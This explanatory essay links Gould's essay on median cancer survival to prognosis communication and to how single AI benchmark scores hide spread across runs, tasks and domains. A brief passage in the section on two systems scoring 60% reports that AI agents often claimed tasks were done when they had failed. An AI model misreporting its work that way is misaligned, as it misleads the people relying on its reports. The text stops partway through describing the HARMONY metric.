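# Gould's "The Median Isn't the Message" and the reporting of AI evaluation results to non-specialists

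## Gould's essay and what a median leaves out

*The Median Isn't the Message* is an essay by Stephen Jay Gould, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, about how a patient should read a survival statistic. Discover magazine published it in June 1985, three years after Gould learned that he had a rare and usually fatal cancer. He argued that a patient can learn much less about his own future from an average survival time than most people suppose, because patients with the same disease live for very different lengths of time. The same problem arises wherever specialists reduce many unequal cases to one number for readers who never see the cases. Ministers, journalists and the public often learn about artificial intelligence (AI) systems from a single score or failure rate, so part of Gould's argument applies to AI evaluation results too.

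### The eight-month median

After surgery in July 1982, Gould asked his doctor for the best technical literature on his disease, abdominal mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the abdomen. She told him there was nothing really worth reading. As soon as he could walk, he went to Harvard's medical library, and within an hour he understood why. The disease was incurable, with a "median mortality of only eight months after discovery". He sat stunned for about fifteen minutes. *Prospective trial for the treatment of malignant peritoneal mesothelioma* (2001) gives a similar figure, a median survival of 5 to 12 months for untreated cases.

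Gould suspected that most people without training in statistics would take "median mortality of eight months" to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months". That reading is wrong because the median is the middle value, with half the cases below it and half above. A patient about whom nothing else is known therefore has an even chance of living longer than eight months.

Gould offered no evidence that people misread the word "median", but Lobb, Butow and colleagues (1999) later found some in *Communicating prognosis in early breast cancer*. They surveyed 100 women in New South Wales within about two months of their diagnosis. 73% did not understand "median" survival, and 43% thought it meant "average" survival. The women were somewhat better educated than Australians in general, so the true rate of misunderstanding is probably higher. Confusing the median with the average is a milder mistake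 than the one Gould had in mind. But a third of the women also believed that a cancer specialist could predict what would happen to an individual patient, which is closer to what he feared.

### Two groups with the same median

Suppose ten patients live for 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 20, 48 and 240 months after diagnosis. This list is a small distribution, the full set of outcomes and how often each occurs. With ten values, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth, 7 and 9, so it is 8 months. The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number, 352 divided by 10, or 35.2 months. Eight of the ten patients die before reaching the mean. The longest survivor accounts for most of the mean. If that patient had died after 60 months instead of 240, the mean would drop to 17.2 months while the median stayed at 8.

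Now take ten others, who live for 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9 months. Their median is also 8, and so is their mean. A doctor who told both groups "median survival, eight months" would be telling both the truth. In the second group "about eight months" is a good forecast for every patient. In the first it fits two people out of ten. So how badly the reading that Gould feared will mislead someone depends on the spread, which is how much real cases differ from one another, and nobody can recover the spread from the median. (Spread is also a separate matter from how unsure researchers are of the median itself.)

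Percentiles partly describe the spread. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of cases falls, and the median is the 50th percentile. In the first group, the 10th percentile is between 2 and 3 months and the 90th is between 48 and 240 months. In the second group, they are 7 and 9 months. The rare outcomes at one end of a distribution are called a tail. Statisticians call the first distribution right-skewed because its tail is longer on the high side than on the low side. The second distribution is symmetrical and has hardly any tail.

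Doctors usually show the whole picture as a survival curve, which gives the share of a group still alive at each time after diagnosis. For the two invented groups it would pass through these points:

| Months after diagnosis | First group still alive | Second group still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 30% |
| 12 | 30% | 0% |
| 24 | 20% | 0% |
| 60 | 10% | 0% |

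At six months the second group looks far better off, and at twelve far worse. The shared median gives no hint of either.

### Gould's argument, step by step

Gould thought people had inherited from Plato a habit of looking for sharp essences, which leads them to treat the mean or median as the hard fact and the differences between patients as noise around it. Evolutionary biologists, he argued, learn that variation is "the hard reality" and that averages are abstractions. He was surely right about individual patients, since nobody in the first group above lives for exactly eight months. *Hope, Statistics and the Overtreatment of Cancer* (2016), a comment on Gould's essay in The Health Care Blog, gives a simpler example: when a player wins or loses $50 on a coin toss, the average result is zero, which no player ever gets.

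Like a survival curve, a median is an abstraction, but it is a true statement about a group and is useful for answering questions about groups, such as whether patients now live longer than they did twenty years ago. However, a median discards a lot of information. *Prognostic Factors in Patients with Peritoneal Mesothelioma Undergoing Cytoreductive Surgery* (Ramspott, Kolmhofer and colleagues, 2026) combines 11 studies of Gould's disease, covering 891 patients. It averages the studies' means, weighted by number of patients, but gives no overall medians, because published medians cannot be validly combined without the data behind them.

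If variation is the reality, a patient has to ask where he falls within it. Gould's first reaction at the library was to ask about his chances of being in the half of patients who would live longer than the median. He read for "a furious and nervous hour" and decided that his chances were very good. He was young, his doctors had caught the disease fairly early, and he would have the best treatment in the country. He added that he had the world to live for, and that he knew how to read the data and not despair.

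Later research supports some of that list. *A review of peritoneal mesothelioma at the Washington Cancer Institute* (2003) followed 68 patients and found that age and the extent of the tumour both predicted survival. Sex did too, but not in Gould's favour, since women did better than men. Ramspott and colleagues found that survival depended on how much tumour remained after surgery, how far it had spread, its cell type and how fast the cells were dividing. Gould mentioned almost none of these factors. Both sets of results come from patients who had an aggressive combination of surgery and heated chemotherapy, and most of the evidence in the 2026 review is of low quality, so they are only a rough check on his reasoning in 1982.

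A deeper difficulty is what philosophers and statisticians call the reference-class problem. A reference class is the group of cases that a statistic describes. Gould belonged to many such groups: everyone with abdominal mesothelioma, men with it, men of about forty with it, men of about forty whose doctors had found it early. Survival differs from group to group, and no rule determines which one to use for him. Narrower groups contain people more like him, but fewer of them. Sweden recorded only 40 cases of the disease between 1999 and 2003, according to *Peritoneal mesothelioma in Sweden* (Cashin, Jansson Palmer and colleagues, 2019). Splitting those 40 patients in two by sex, again by age and again by stage would leave about five people in each group, too few for a useful survival curve.

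Even for the widest class, the survival rate depends on which cases are counted. Doctors discovered six of those 40 Swedish cases only at autopsy, and Cashin and colleagues left them out. Of the other 34 patients, 15 (44%) lived for at least a year. Including the six as survival times of zero lowers the figure to 38%. A living patient should clearly use the 44% figure, but someone who sees only "one-year survival" in a summary can't tell which figure it is.

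A frightened patient also has a strong reason to place himself in the class with the better prognosis. *The Message Isn't as Mean as We May Think* (LeBlanc, 2013), an oncologist's reply to Gould, cites a study of older patients with acute leukaemia in which 74% expected a better than even chance of cure, while 89% of their doctors' estimates were 10% or less. Gould was right to ask which class he belonged to, but we cannot tell from the essay whether he answered without bias.

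Before he looked at the curve, Gould reasoned that it had to be right-skewed. Nobody can survive for less than zero months, so the half of the patients who die sooner must all die between zero and eight months, while the other half can live for years. But the floor at zero doesn't by itself imply a skew, since the second invented group has the same floor and no skew. The floor does imply that a symmetrical distribution with a median of eight months cannot extend past sixteen, so if some patients live much longer than that, the distribution is not symmetrical.

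Gould found that some mesothelioma patients lived several years beyond the median. The Swedish figures have the same pattern. Median survival among patients from 1999 to 2003 was seven months, yet 27% were alive after two years and 14% after five. A reader who knew only the median would be unlikely to guess that so many patients lived that long.

It is less clear how much comfort Gould was entitled to take from this. He wrote, "I saw no reason why I shouldn't be in that small tail," but the lack of a reason to expect a bad outcome is not a reason to expect a good one. Suppose a patient in the first invented group somehow knew he would outlive the median. The five people who do so live for 9, 12, 20, 48 and 240 months, so three of the five die within two years. Being in the better half therefore doesn't mean being in the tail, but Gould's essay moves from one to the other without distinguishing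 them.

In a passage quoted by MedCity News (2010), the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande accepted that there is almost always a long tail and saw nothing wrong with looking for it, unless doing so means failing to prepare for the far likelier outcome. He complained that American medicine had organised itself around the tail and was handing out "the medical equivalent of lottery tickets". The same curve could support both his point and Gould's, since Gould wanted patients to see its right-hand end and Gawande wanted them to notice how few people are there.

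Gould's last point was that a distribution holds only for the circumstances that produced it: "If circumstances change, the distribution may alter." The eight-month median described patients on conventional treatment, and he had joined a trial of an experimental one. In Sweden, median survival rose from 7 months in 1999–2003 to 15 months in 2011–2015, and five-year survival rose from 14% to 29%. Cashin and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to surgery with heated chemotherapy, which Sweden introduced nationally in 2011. But only six of the 62 later patients had it, so better drugs and better diagnosis probably also played a part. Ramspott and colleagues report medians of up to 50 months for patients who had surgery, but surgeons choose whom to operate on, so these patients are again a different reference class.

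So the old figure may well not have applied to Gould, but he couldn't tell whether it was too low or too high for him. New treatments sometimes shorten lives, and nobody yet had a survival curve for his. He hoped to be in the first cohort of a better distribution, but added the qualification "if fortune holds".

### Twenty more years

Gould lived for about twenty years after a diagnosis with a median survival of eight months. When he reprinted the essay in a book in 1991, he added the footnote "So far so good." India Environment Portal's *Contending with Darwin* (2002) records that he died of lung cancer on 20 May 2002, at the age of 60.

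Those twenty years are weak evidence at best that Gould had read the curve correctly. In any long-tailed distribution of survival times, some patients live far longer than the median, whatever they believe about it. In the first invented group, one in ten lives 240 months. Survivors' stories are also more likely to reach the public. Other patients may have reasoned just as Gould did in 1982 and died the following spring. A fair test would take many patients who had placed themselves in the better half and count how many were right.

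Doctors have met this problem with other famous patients. In *How Should Clinicians Respond When Patients Are Influenced by Celebrities’ Cancer Stories?*, Yerramilli, Charrow and Caplan (2018) discuss the American senator John McCain, who had a brain cancer that only about a quarter of patients survive for two years. Press coverage dwelt on his toughness, and they worry that other patients took this as a promise about their own chances. A single survivor can show that some patients live far beyond the median, but not how many do.

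### Does attitude prolong life?

Gould made a medical claim alongside the statistical one. He wrote that among patients matched for cancer, age, class and health, those with a positive attitude and a strong will to live tend to live longer, perhaps because mental states affect the immune system. He cited no study, but he quoted the immunologist Peter Medawar, who had told him that the best prescription for success against cancer was "a sanguine personality". The arithmetic about medians doesn't depend on this claim, but two of the five advantages Gould counted in his own favour, having the world to live for and not despairing, do depend on it.

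The evidence has mostly gone against him. Coyne, Pajak and colleagues (2007), in *Emotional well-being does not predict survival in head and neck cancer patients*, used data from two clinical trials in which patients completed a questionnaire on their emotional state at the start. According to the American Cancer Society's press release on the study, *Cancer Survival is Not Influenced by a Patient's Emotional Status* (2007), it included 1,093 patients, of whom 646 died, enough deaths to reveal even a small effect. Emotional well-being did not predict survival overall or in any subgroup, but clinical and demographic factors did.

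A defender of Gould could reply that feeling well on the day of a questionnaire is not the same as having a will to fight. According to *Fighting spirit expressed by women with breast cancer*, an early study of 57 patients found that those with more "fighting spirit" were more likely to survive, but a follow-up with 578 patients did not, nor did most later studies. The evidence on optimism is more mixed. In *Dispositional optimism and all-cause mortality after esophageal cancer surgery*, Liu, Pettersson and colleagues (2022) followed 335 Swedish patients and found no significant effect overall. Optimists did live longer among patients with earlier-stage tumours before the COVID-19 pandemic, but a result found only in such a narrow subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

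The best evidence for Gould's side comes from studies of depression. *Depression increases cancer mortality by 23–83%* pooled 65 studies and found higher death rates among depressed patients in all the main cancers it covered, though results varied widely between studies. Cause and effect could run the other way, since a patient whose cancer is advancing has good reason to be depressed. *Depressive Symptoms, Socioeconomic Position, and Mortality in Older People* partly supports this explanation, because its link between depressive symptoms and cancer deaths disappeared once the researchers excluded people who died within a year of answering the questions.

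Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides which patients receive psychological help. *Psychological intervention improves quality of life in patients with early-stage cancer* combined 14 trials with 2,683 patients and compared death rates with and without the help. The ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a confidence interval (the range that expresses how uncertain an estimate is) of 0.95 to 1.07. *Stress Management Interventions to Facilitate Psychological and Physiological Adaptation* describes an earlier analysis of 15 trials that found no benefit overall but a 41% lower risk of dying from cancer in the six trials whose patients had no metastases. The 41% looks fragile, because those six trials had 1,448 patients, while the 14 trials, also of people with early-stage cancer, had nearly twice as many and showed no benefit.

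Psychological help seems to make patients' lives better, which is reason enough to offer it. But there is no good evidence that optimism would have kept Gould alive, so the two advantages that depended on it should be removed from his list, leaving his age, the early diagnosis and the quality of his treatment.

### From patients to AI systems

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The testers might give the system several hundred programming problems or try repeatedly to get dangerous instructions out of it. When a company releases a model, it usually reports these tests in a system card, a document that can run to hundreds of pages. Few ministers will read one. They are more likely to see a policy briefing, a few pages in which officials or advisers set out what they think a decision-maker needs to know. The briefing may give a single number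 in place of a long table of results.

That figure is usually a mean, such as the percentage of problems a system solved, or a rate, such as how often it gave a harmful answer, rather than a median. Much the same questions apply to it as to Gould's eight-month median. The cases behind it may be nearly alike or very different. The task the reader cares about may be nothing like the tasks in the test, which is the reference-class problem again. The result also may not hold once people use the system under other conditions.

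Unlike Gould, who wanted to know where his own case would fall on the curve, the minister is dealing with a system that millions of people may use. Nearly every outcome in the distribution, including those in the tail, will therefore happen to somebody.

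## How cancer doctors turned a median into a range

Gould had to find the spread of survival times himself, in a medical library, while recovering from surgery. Since 2005 Martin Stockler, Belinda Kiely and their colleagues, mostly oncologists in Sydney, have worked on a way for doctors to explain it in an ordinary consultation. The doctor gives three scenarios instead of one median. The worst case covers the tenth of similar patients who die soonest, the typical case covers the middle half, and the best case covers the tenth who live longest. The doctor only has to estimate the median for similar patients, because the other figures are simple multiples of it.

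In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) thought a single number such as "6 months" was a bad answer to "How long have I got?" because it suggests more precision than doctors have. Patients also tend to hear it as a limit, like the one who says, a year later, that his last doctor gave him six months. Gould feared a very similar misreading. But in an earlier audit of 118 recorded first consultations about incurable cancer, only a third of the patients heard any number at all.

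### Where the multiples come from

Suppose that every patient in a group has the same risk of dying in the next month, and that this risk never changes. The group then halves at a steady rate, like a radioactive substance. If the median is m months, half the patients are alive after m months, a quarter after 2m and an eighth after 3m. In general, the share alive at time t is

share alive = 2^(−t/m)

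To find when a given share of patients will have died, set the left-hand side to the share still alive and solve for t. When 10% have died, 90% are alive, so 2^(−t/m) = 0.9. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives t = m × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15m. The same steps give 0.42m for 25% dead, 2m for 75% and 3.3m for 90%. (The same arithmetic would describe an AI system with a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task.)

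The multiples that the Sydney group now recommends are rounder:

| Share who have died | Multiple if risk is constant | Multiple used in clinics | Constant risk, median 12 months | Clinic rule, median 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | ¼ | 1.8 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 0.42 | ½ | 5 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 2 | 2 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3 | 40 months | 36 months |

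(The group counts percentiles by the share still alive, so its "90th percentile" is the time by which 10% have died, which most statisticians would call the 10th.)

The biggest gap is in the first row. If risk were constant, 16% of patients would die within a quarter of the median, not 10%. Stockler and colleagues originally put the worst case at one-sixth of the median and the best case at three to four times the median, which is almost exactly what the formula gives. They changed the worst case to a quarter after measuring survival curves from published trials, where fewer people die early than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that trials exclude patients whom doctors expect to die within a few months, which *Accentuating the Positive* (Kiely and Stockler, 2019) mentions in connection with breast cancer. So a worst case of a quarter of the median may be too hopeful for patients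 too ill to enter a trial.

If the median survival is 12 months, a doctor would tell the patient that the worst case is less than 3 months, the typical case is 6 to 24 months, and the best case is 36 months or more. The typical range extends 6 months below the median and 12 months above it, so it keeps the right skew that Gould worked out.

The labels need explaining. "Worst case" means the worst tenth, which is not all that rare, and half of all patients fall outside the "typical" range. By design, about 30% of patients fall into gaps between the three scenarios, such as someone who lives for 4 months or for 30. A doctor who doesn't explain these gaps could leave patients thinking they have heard every possibility.

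Four numbers are also easier to get wrong than one. *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022) gave this same 12-month example, but the published sentence was missing words and ran from "the worst-case" straight to "36 months or longer". A reader new to the method would have thought the worst case was three years. The *Correction to* the paper (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2024) restored the missing words almost two years later.

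### Good for groups, poor for individuals

Stockler and colleagues tested the idea on patients newly referred to 11 oncologists at a Sydney hospital. For each patient with incurable cancer, the oncologist estimated how long 90%, 50% and the best 10% of similar patients would live. Over a median follow-up of 35 months, 86 of the 102 patients died. Median survival was 12 months.

The forecasts were very good for groups of patients. Exactly half of the patients lived at least as long as their predicted median, and 10% died sooner than the time their oncologist had given for the worst tenth. But 17% outlived the time given for the best tenth, so the oncologists were, if anything, too pessimistic about long survival. Sixteen patients were still alive when the data were analysed, and Stockler and colleagues expected the underestimate to be clearer in the final figures.

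The predictions were poor forecasts for individuals. Only 5% of patients died within a month of the predicted time, and 32% within three months. By a looser standard, which counts a prediction as accurate if it is within a third of the actual survival time, 29% were accurate. The inaccurate predictions were split fairly evenly between too optimistic and too pessimistic.

The formula suggests that the oncologists are not to blame for this. Under constant risk, even a doctor who knew the exact median for every patient's group would meet that standard only about 24% of the time, because patients vary too much for any single number to do much better.

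The ranges were more reliable than the point forecasts. In the 2005 study, 61% of patients lived for between half and double their predicted median, compared with the 46% expected if the risk of death were constant. That result calls for caution because the oncologists recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, probably the more straightforward ones. But Nahm and colleagues later got similar results from 33 oncologists and 222 patients, this time using the clinic multiples. They found that 7% of patients died within a quarter of the estimated time (target 5–10%), 51% lived for between half and double it (target 50%), and 13% lived for at least three times as long (target 10%).

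### When the curve has a different shape

The multiples work only if survival curves keep roughly the same shape, and newer drugs can change that shape. Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, checked the multiples against survival curves from 15 trials with 8,025 patients. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within about a third of the true value. For targeted drugs, which attack cancers with particular mutations, a quarter of the median gave an accurate worst case in four of the five treatment groups that could be checked. For immunotherapy, which helps the patient's own immune system attack the cancer, that estimate was inaccurate in all ten groups. Half the median, the lower end of the typical range, was accurate in three of the ten (the abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match).

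Each of these immunotherapy errors made early deaths look rarer than they were. Among patients who had a single immunotherapy drug as their first treatment, median survival averaged 36.5 months, so the rule would put the worst case at about nine months. But a tenth of the patients had died by 4.4 months, and a quarter by about 11. Smith-Uffen and colleagues found that one-sixth of the median was a better estimate of when a tenth of patients had died, and one-third was a better estimate for a quarter.

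A mixed group of patients would produce this pattern. If a drug does nothing for some people and keeps many of the others alive for years, the long survivors pull the median up, but the people it doesn't help still die as early as before. A fixed fraction of the new median then overstates how long they have. Immunotherapy probably lengthens the upper tail too, because responses to it tend to last, but nobody could measure that here because none of the trials had followed patients until only a tenth were alive. For these patients, Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest giving the percentage alive after one, two and five years instead.

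The median can also come from the wrong patients, which is Gould's reference-class problem. Kiely and Stockler discuss a comparison in advanced lung cancer, where median survival was 27 months among 165 patients in one trial but 4 months among 44,387 patients in an American cancer registry. Applying the multiples gives a typical range of about 14 to 54 months from the trial and 2 to 8 months from the registry. Some of the difference comes from newer treatments, since the trial patients were diagnosed more recently. In breast cancer, Kiely and Stockler found gaps of only two or three months between trials and ordinary practice. But a doctor who starts from the wrong median will get all three scenarios wrong, and the extra detail may make them sound more trustworthy than they are.

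The rule also fails for the longest survivors in the registry. Three times the median would be 12 months, but the longest-surviving tenth of patients lived for at least 21 months.

### What patients and doctors thought of it

Nahm and colleagues describe their group's earlier survey of 505 people with experience of cancer, in which 88% said they would want all three scenarios for their own prognosis and 5% said they would want a single estimate of the median. When asked about explaining life expectancy to an imaginary patient, 93% thought three scenarios would be helpful and 69% thought the median alone would be. Fewer people expected the scenarios to upset the patient (24%) than expected the median to (36%).

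In a 2022 study, oncologists gave patients scenarios for their own survival, with a printed summary to take home. Of the patients who returned questionnaires, 91% found the explanation helpful, as did 91% of relatives and 84% of the other health professionals involved in their care. But 41% of patients also found it upsetting, while the oncologists judged it upsetting for the patient in only 16% of consultations.

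These figures support the method less strongly than they seem to. Every patient in the 2022 study received the three scenarios, so there was no comparison group that heard only a median. The oncologists may also have picked patients likely to welcome the information, and 55 of the 201 who agreed to take part never returned a questionnaire. When Nahm and colleagues asked about each piece of information separately, 92% found the best case helpful, 81% the worst case, and 78% the time that half of similar patients would outlive. So most patients found the median helpful too, at least when someone explained it.

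### Does the hopeful tail encourage overtreatment?

The main objection to showing patients the tail is that many will accept harsh treatment in the hope of being in it. Saurabh Jha made this argument about Gould in an essay for The Health Care Blog. Most patients who wish to be lucky outliers won't be, Jha wrote, and "the difference between hope and reality, therefore, is overtreatment." Jha thought hope raised end-of-life medical costs more than doctors' pay or fear of lawsuits did. An oncologist friend of Jha's gives patients with hopeless prognoses one treatment after another because they come for hope.

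Jha was not writing about the three scenarios, and their defenders can reasonably reply that the doctor also states the worst case. Kiely and Stockler want patients to prepare for the worst case while hoping for a best case that one in ten similar patients will reach. They think this gives more realistic hope than stories about exceptional survivors. A median on its own can also encourage overtreatment. CancerNetwork's *Discussing Cancer Prognosis* gives the example of a patient with a median survival of five years, which sounds like good news. By the one-sixth rule, one in ten such patients will die within ten months, and a patient who has heard only "five years" may pursue aggressive treatment when death is already close.

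Jha also asked which case a doctor should mention first. In the 2022 study, 34% of patients wanted to hear the typical case first, 20% the best case and 10% the worst, while 36% didn't mind.

The reply works only if doctors give the worst case enough weight, and without prompting they may not. *Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care* reports that when oncologists mentioned exceptions to the average, they often stressed the good ones. One told a woman with breast cancer that average survival was two to three years, that some women were alive after 15 and that some deteriorated very fast. The doctor then advised her to "hold on to the exceptions", meaning the long survivors. If the risk of death stayed constant, at most about 3% of patients with that median would live for 15 years.

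The best direct test of the objection is *Effects of prognostic communication strategies on prognostic perceptions* (van der Velden, Smets and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 1,036 Dutch adults without cancer a filmed consultation with a man whose oesophageal cancer had spread, and asked them to imagine being him. In the versions that gave a prognosis, the oncologist gave the median alone, the median and the best case, or the median with both the best and worst cases. The shares of viewers who then chose chemotherapy were 49%, 56% and 54%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and adding the scenarios had no significant effect on how likely viewers thought the man was to die within a year.

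This should reassure defenders of the method only a little, because with about 200 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a 3-point fall to a 17-point rise in the choice of chemotherapy when the doctor adds the best case. A 17-point rise would be a serious problem. The comparison was also less clear because 60% of viewers who had not seen the extra scenarios thought they had. Van der Velden and colleagues suggest that the median may already have conveyed those scenarios, since the oncologist explained that half of patients die within 11 months and the other half live longer. If so, explaining a median properly may tell patients some of what they would learn from the three scenarios.

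Using numbers at all made a bigger difference. After hearing figures, 45% of viewers chose chemotherapy, compared with 61% after hearing vaguer phrases. Perhaps "some time" makes months of treatment sound more worthwhile than a stated number of months does.

### Whether beliefs became more accurate

Nahm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess what patients understood, and patients can find an explanation helpful without understanding it. They did not ask patients a few weeks later how long they expected to live, or compare their treatment choices with those of patients who had heard only a median. The accuracy studies didn't measure understanding either, because they tested whether the doctors' forecasts were right, and a patient can misunderstand a correct forecast.

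Van der Velden and colleagues did measure beliefs, but only minutes after the video and in people who were not ill. They also treated a higher estimate of the risk of death as a sign of better understanding, because patients are usually too optimistic. That assumption is doubtful here, because a median survival of 11 months means the chance of dying within a year of starting chemotherapy is only a little over half. Viewers who heard numbers put it at 65% on average and those who heard vaguer phrases at 56%, so the average estimate was more accurate with the vaguer phrases.

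Other attempts to correct patients' beliefs give little reason to assume that better information will be enough. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* (Dong, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of booklets, videos, guided discussions and palliative care, with 1,780 patients in total. Most of these interventions did not improve patients' understanding of their prognosis, but ten of the 13 studies had a high risk of bias, so neither the failures nor the successes are very certain.

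One of the larger trials suggests that educational materials can fail simply because patients don't use them. In *Improving Informed Consent for Palliative Chemotherapy*, researchers gave patients with advanced bowel or pancreatic cancer a booklet and access to a video about their treatment. Patient advocates and oncologists had rated both highly. Three months later, 53% of these patients understood that chemotherapy was not at all likely to cure them, compared with 56% of patients who had received only the usual materials. Most patients had said they wanted as much information as possible, but after two weeks only 41% of those who answered had watched the video. The survival figures were optional, and in the booklet they were on two sealed pages.

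## What varies behind a single AI score

Most AI evaluations report a mean rather than a median. Testers mark each try as a pass or a fail and calculate the percentage of passes, which is the mean when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. A median would be almost useless here because it would show only whether more or less than half of the tries passed.

In the Remote Labor Index, a typical example, human judges compare an AI system's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation or web apps, with a paid professional's. The headline figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 15.8%, about double the 8.3% of the company's Opus 4.8.

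A pass rate gives readers more information than Gould's median did in one respect. Many different sets of survival times have a median of eight months, but a score of 60% always means 60 passes and 40 fails in every hundred tries. The score doesn't show which kinds of task the system fails, though. A client who wants a web app can't tell from a score of 15.8% whether the system does acceptable work on one web app in six, or on most web apps and no architecture projects.

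### Runs, tasks and people

Results vary between repeated runs of the same task because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A system that fixes a bug on Monday may fail to fix the same bug on Tuesday. This variation is hard to see in headline scores. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which ranks systems on office workflows that involve several apps, gives run-to-run variance as "typically within 1%", but that figure describes the overall score, not individual tasks. Suppose a system had a 10% chance of passing each of 600 tasks, with luck alone deciding which ones it passed. Its score would still be within about 1.2 points of 10% in two runs out of three, because the lucky passes and unlucky fails would nearly cancel out.

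Results also vary between tasks and between whole domains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164. A software company that chose by the overall score would pick the model that scored lower on software engineering.

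Some gaps between domains are hard to put into numbers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, described a newer Anthropic model as close to human experts on most intellectual work at a computer, but "jagged", falling well behind them in some areas. Mollick added that the gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to warn people about.

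The same system can also help one person much more than another, partly because its accuracy varies between domains, including languages. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-language models, cites a test on which three older open models were 14.7, 7.8 and 6.9 percentage points less accurate in Arabic than in English. The English scores therefore overstate how accurate these models are for someone who speaks only Arabic.

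### Two systems that both score 60%

Suppose two systems take the same ten-task test many times, and both average 60%. The first, Fixed, always solves the same six tasks and never the other four. The second, Variable, has a 60% chance of solving each task on every run, regardless of earlier runs.

Suppose each system tries the same randomly chosen task, one of the ten, five times. Fixed succeeds every time if the task is one of its six and never otherwise, so it has a 60% chance of at least one success and the same chance of five. Variable fails all five times with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so it has about a 99% chance of at least one success. But its chance of five successes is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

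Real systems are probably somewhere in between. A third invented system, Mixed, solves five of the tasks 90% of the time and the other five 30% of the time, so it also averages 60%.

| System | Average score | At least one success in five tries | Five successes in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 60% | 92% | 30% |
| Variable | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Which system is better depends on the user. A programmer who can quickly check whether the code works should prefer Variable, because a few more tries will nearly always produce something usable. A company that has to run the same process every night should prefer Fixed, as long as it knows which six tasks the system can do and gives the other four to people.

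The programmer's advantage depends on recognising a success, and the systems' own reports are a poor guide. In one analysis that Zapier describes, 72% of failures by Anthropic's Opus came with a report that the task was done, as did 84% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Google's Gemini. Someone who relies on such reports will succeed with Variable much less than 99% of the time, since they may stop at the first false success.

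The difference between these systems can be stated exactly. Let p be a system's chance of passing a particular task and m its average score. The variance of the results, which is their average squared distance from the mean, then splits into two parts:

average of p(1 − p) over the tasks + variance of p between tasks = m(1 − m)

The total spread is the spread between runs of the same task plus the spread between tasks. The average score determines this total, but not how it is divided between the two. For a score of 60%, the total is always 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. All of it lies between tasks for Fixed and between runs for Variable. For Mixed, 0.15 lies between runs and 0.09 between tasks.

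A test that runs each task only once can't show the division either. Fixed and Variable would both pass about 60% of the tasks, and nobody could tell which passes were due to luck. To show it, the testers have to repeat the same tasks and publish the results for each task.

### More questions don't reduce the spread

Leaderboards often print a margin next to each average, and readers can easily mistake that margin for the spread of results. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which test AI systems on professional work, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% ±4.7% on long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The margin is presumably a confidence interval. If so, the system's true average on tasks of this kind is probably between about 71% and 80%. The margin doesn't mean that the system does between 71% and 80% of each job properly, or that it is about as good at law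 as at banking.

The size of a confidence interval depends on how many questions the testers asked. For a pass rate of 60% on n separate questions, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 100 questions, the margin is nearly 10 points either way; with 400 it is about 5, and with 10,000 about 1. But asking 10,000 questions would not change the table above. Variable would still have only an 8% chance of five successes in a row, and Fixed would still fail four tasks in ten every time. A very narrow margin may even make things worse if readers take it to mean the system is consistent, a confusion researchers have studied in experiments.

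The margin also leaves out mistakes in the test itself. *Jais 3* describes using three AI judges to check 15 sets of Arabic test questions and removing the 5.3% of questions that all three flagged as flawed. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15, when there are now 32. Adding a thousand questions of the same quality would narrow the margin without correcting the score.

### HARMONY, a measure of uneven performance

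An average can hide gaps between domains, and one remedy is to publish a second number alongside it to warn readers about them. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposed one called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1. A high value is supposed to mean that the average represents the system's performance across the whole benchmark.

The calculation starts by sorting the benchmark's questions into groups. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not use subject headings. They looked at the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers, treated two questions as similar if those probabilities were similar, and let a clustering program find between 2 and 20 groups. The groups therefore differ from model to model. The next step is to work out the model's accuracy in each group and give the group a closeness score:

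closeness = exp(−((group accuracy − overall accuracy) / b)²)

A group whose accuracy equals the overall average gets a closeness of 1, and one far from the average gets a closeness near 0. The scale b decides what counts as far. It grows with the typical gap between groups and never drops below 2 percentage points. Each group's closeness is then multiplied by its share of the questions, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Call these rescaled shares p. With k groups,

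HARMONY = −(sum of p × log p) / log k

This is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided, rescaled so that a perfectly even division gives 1.

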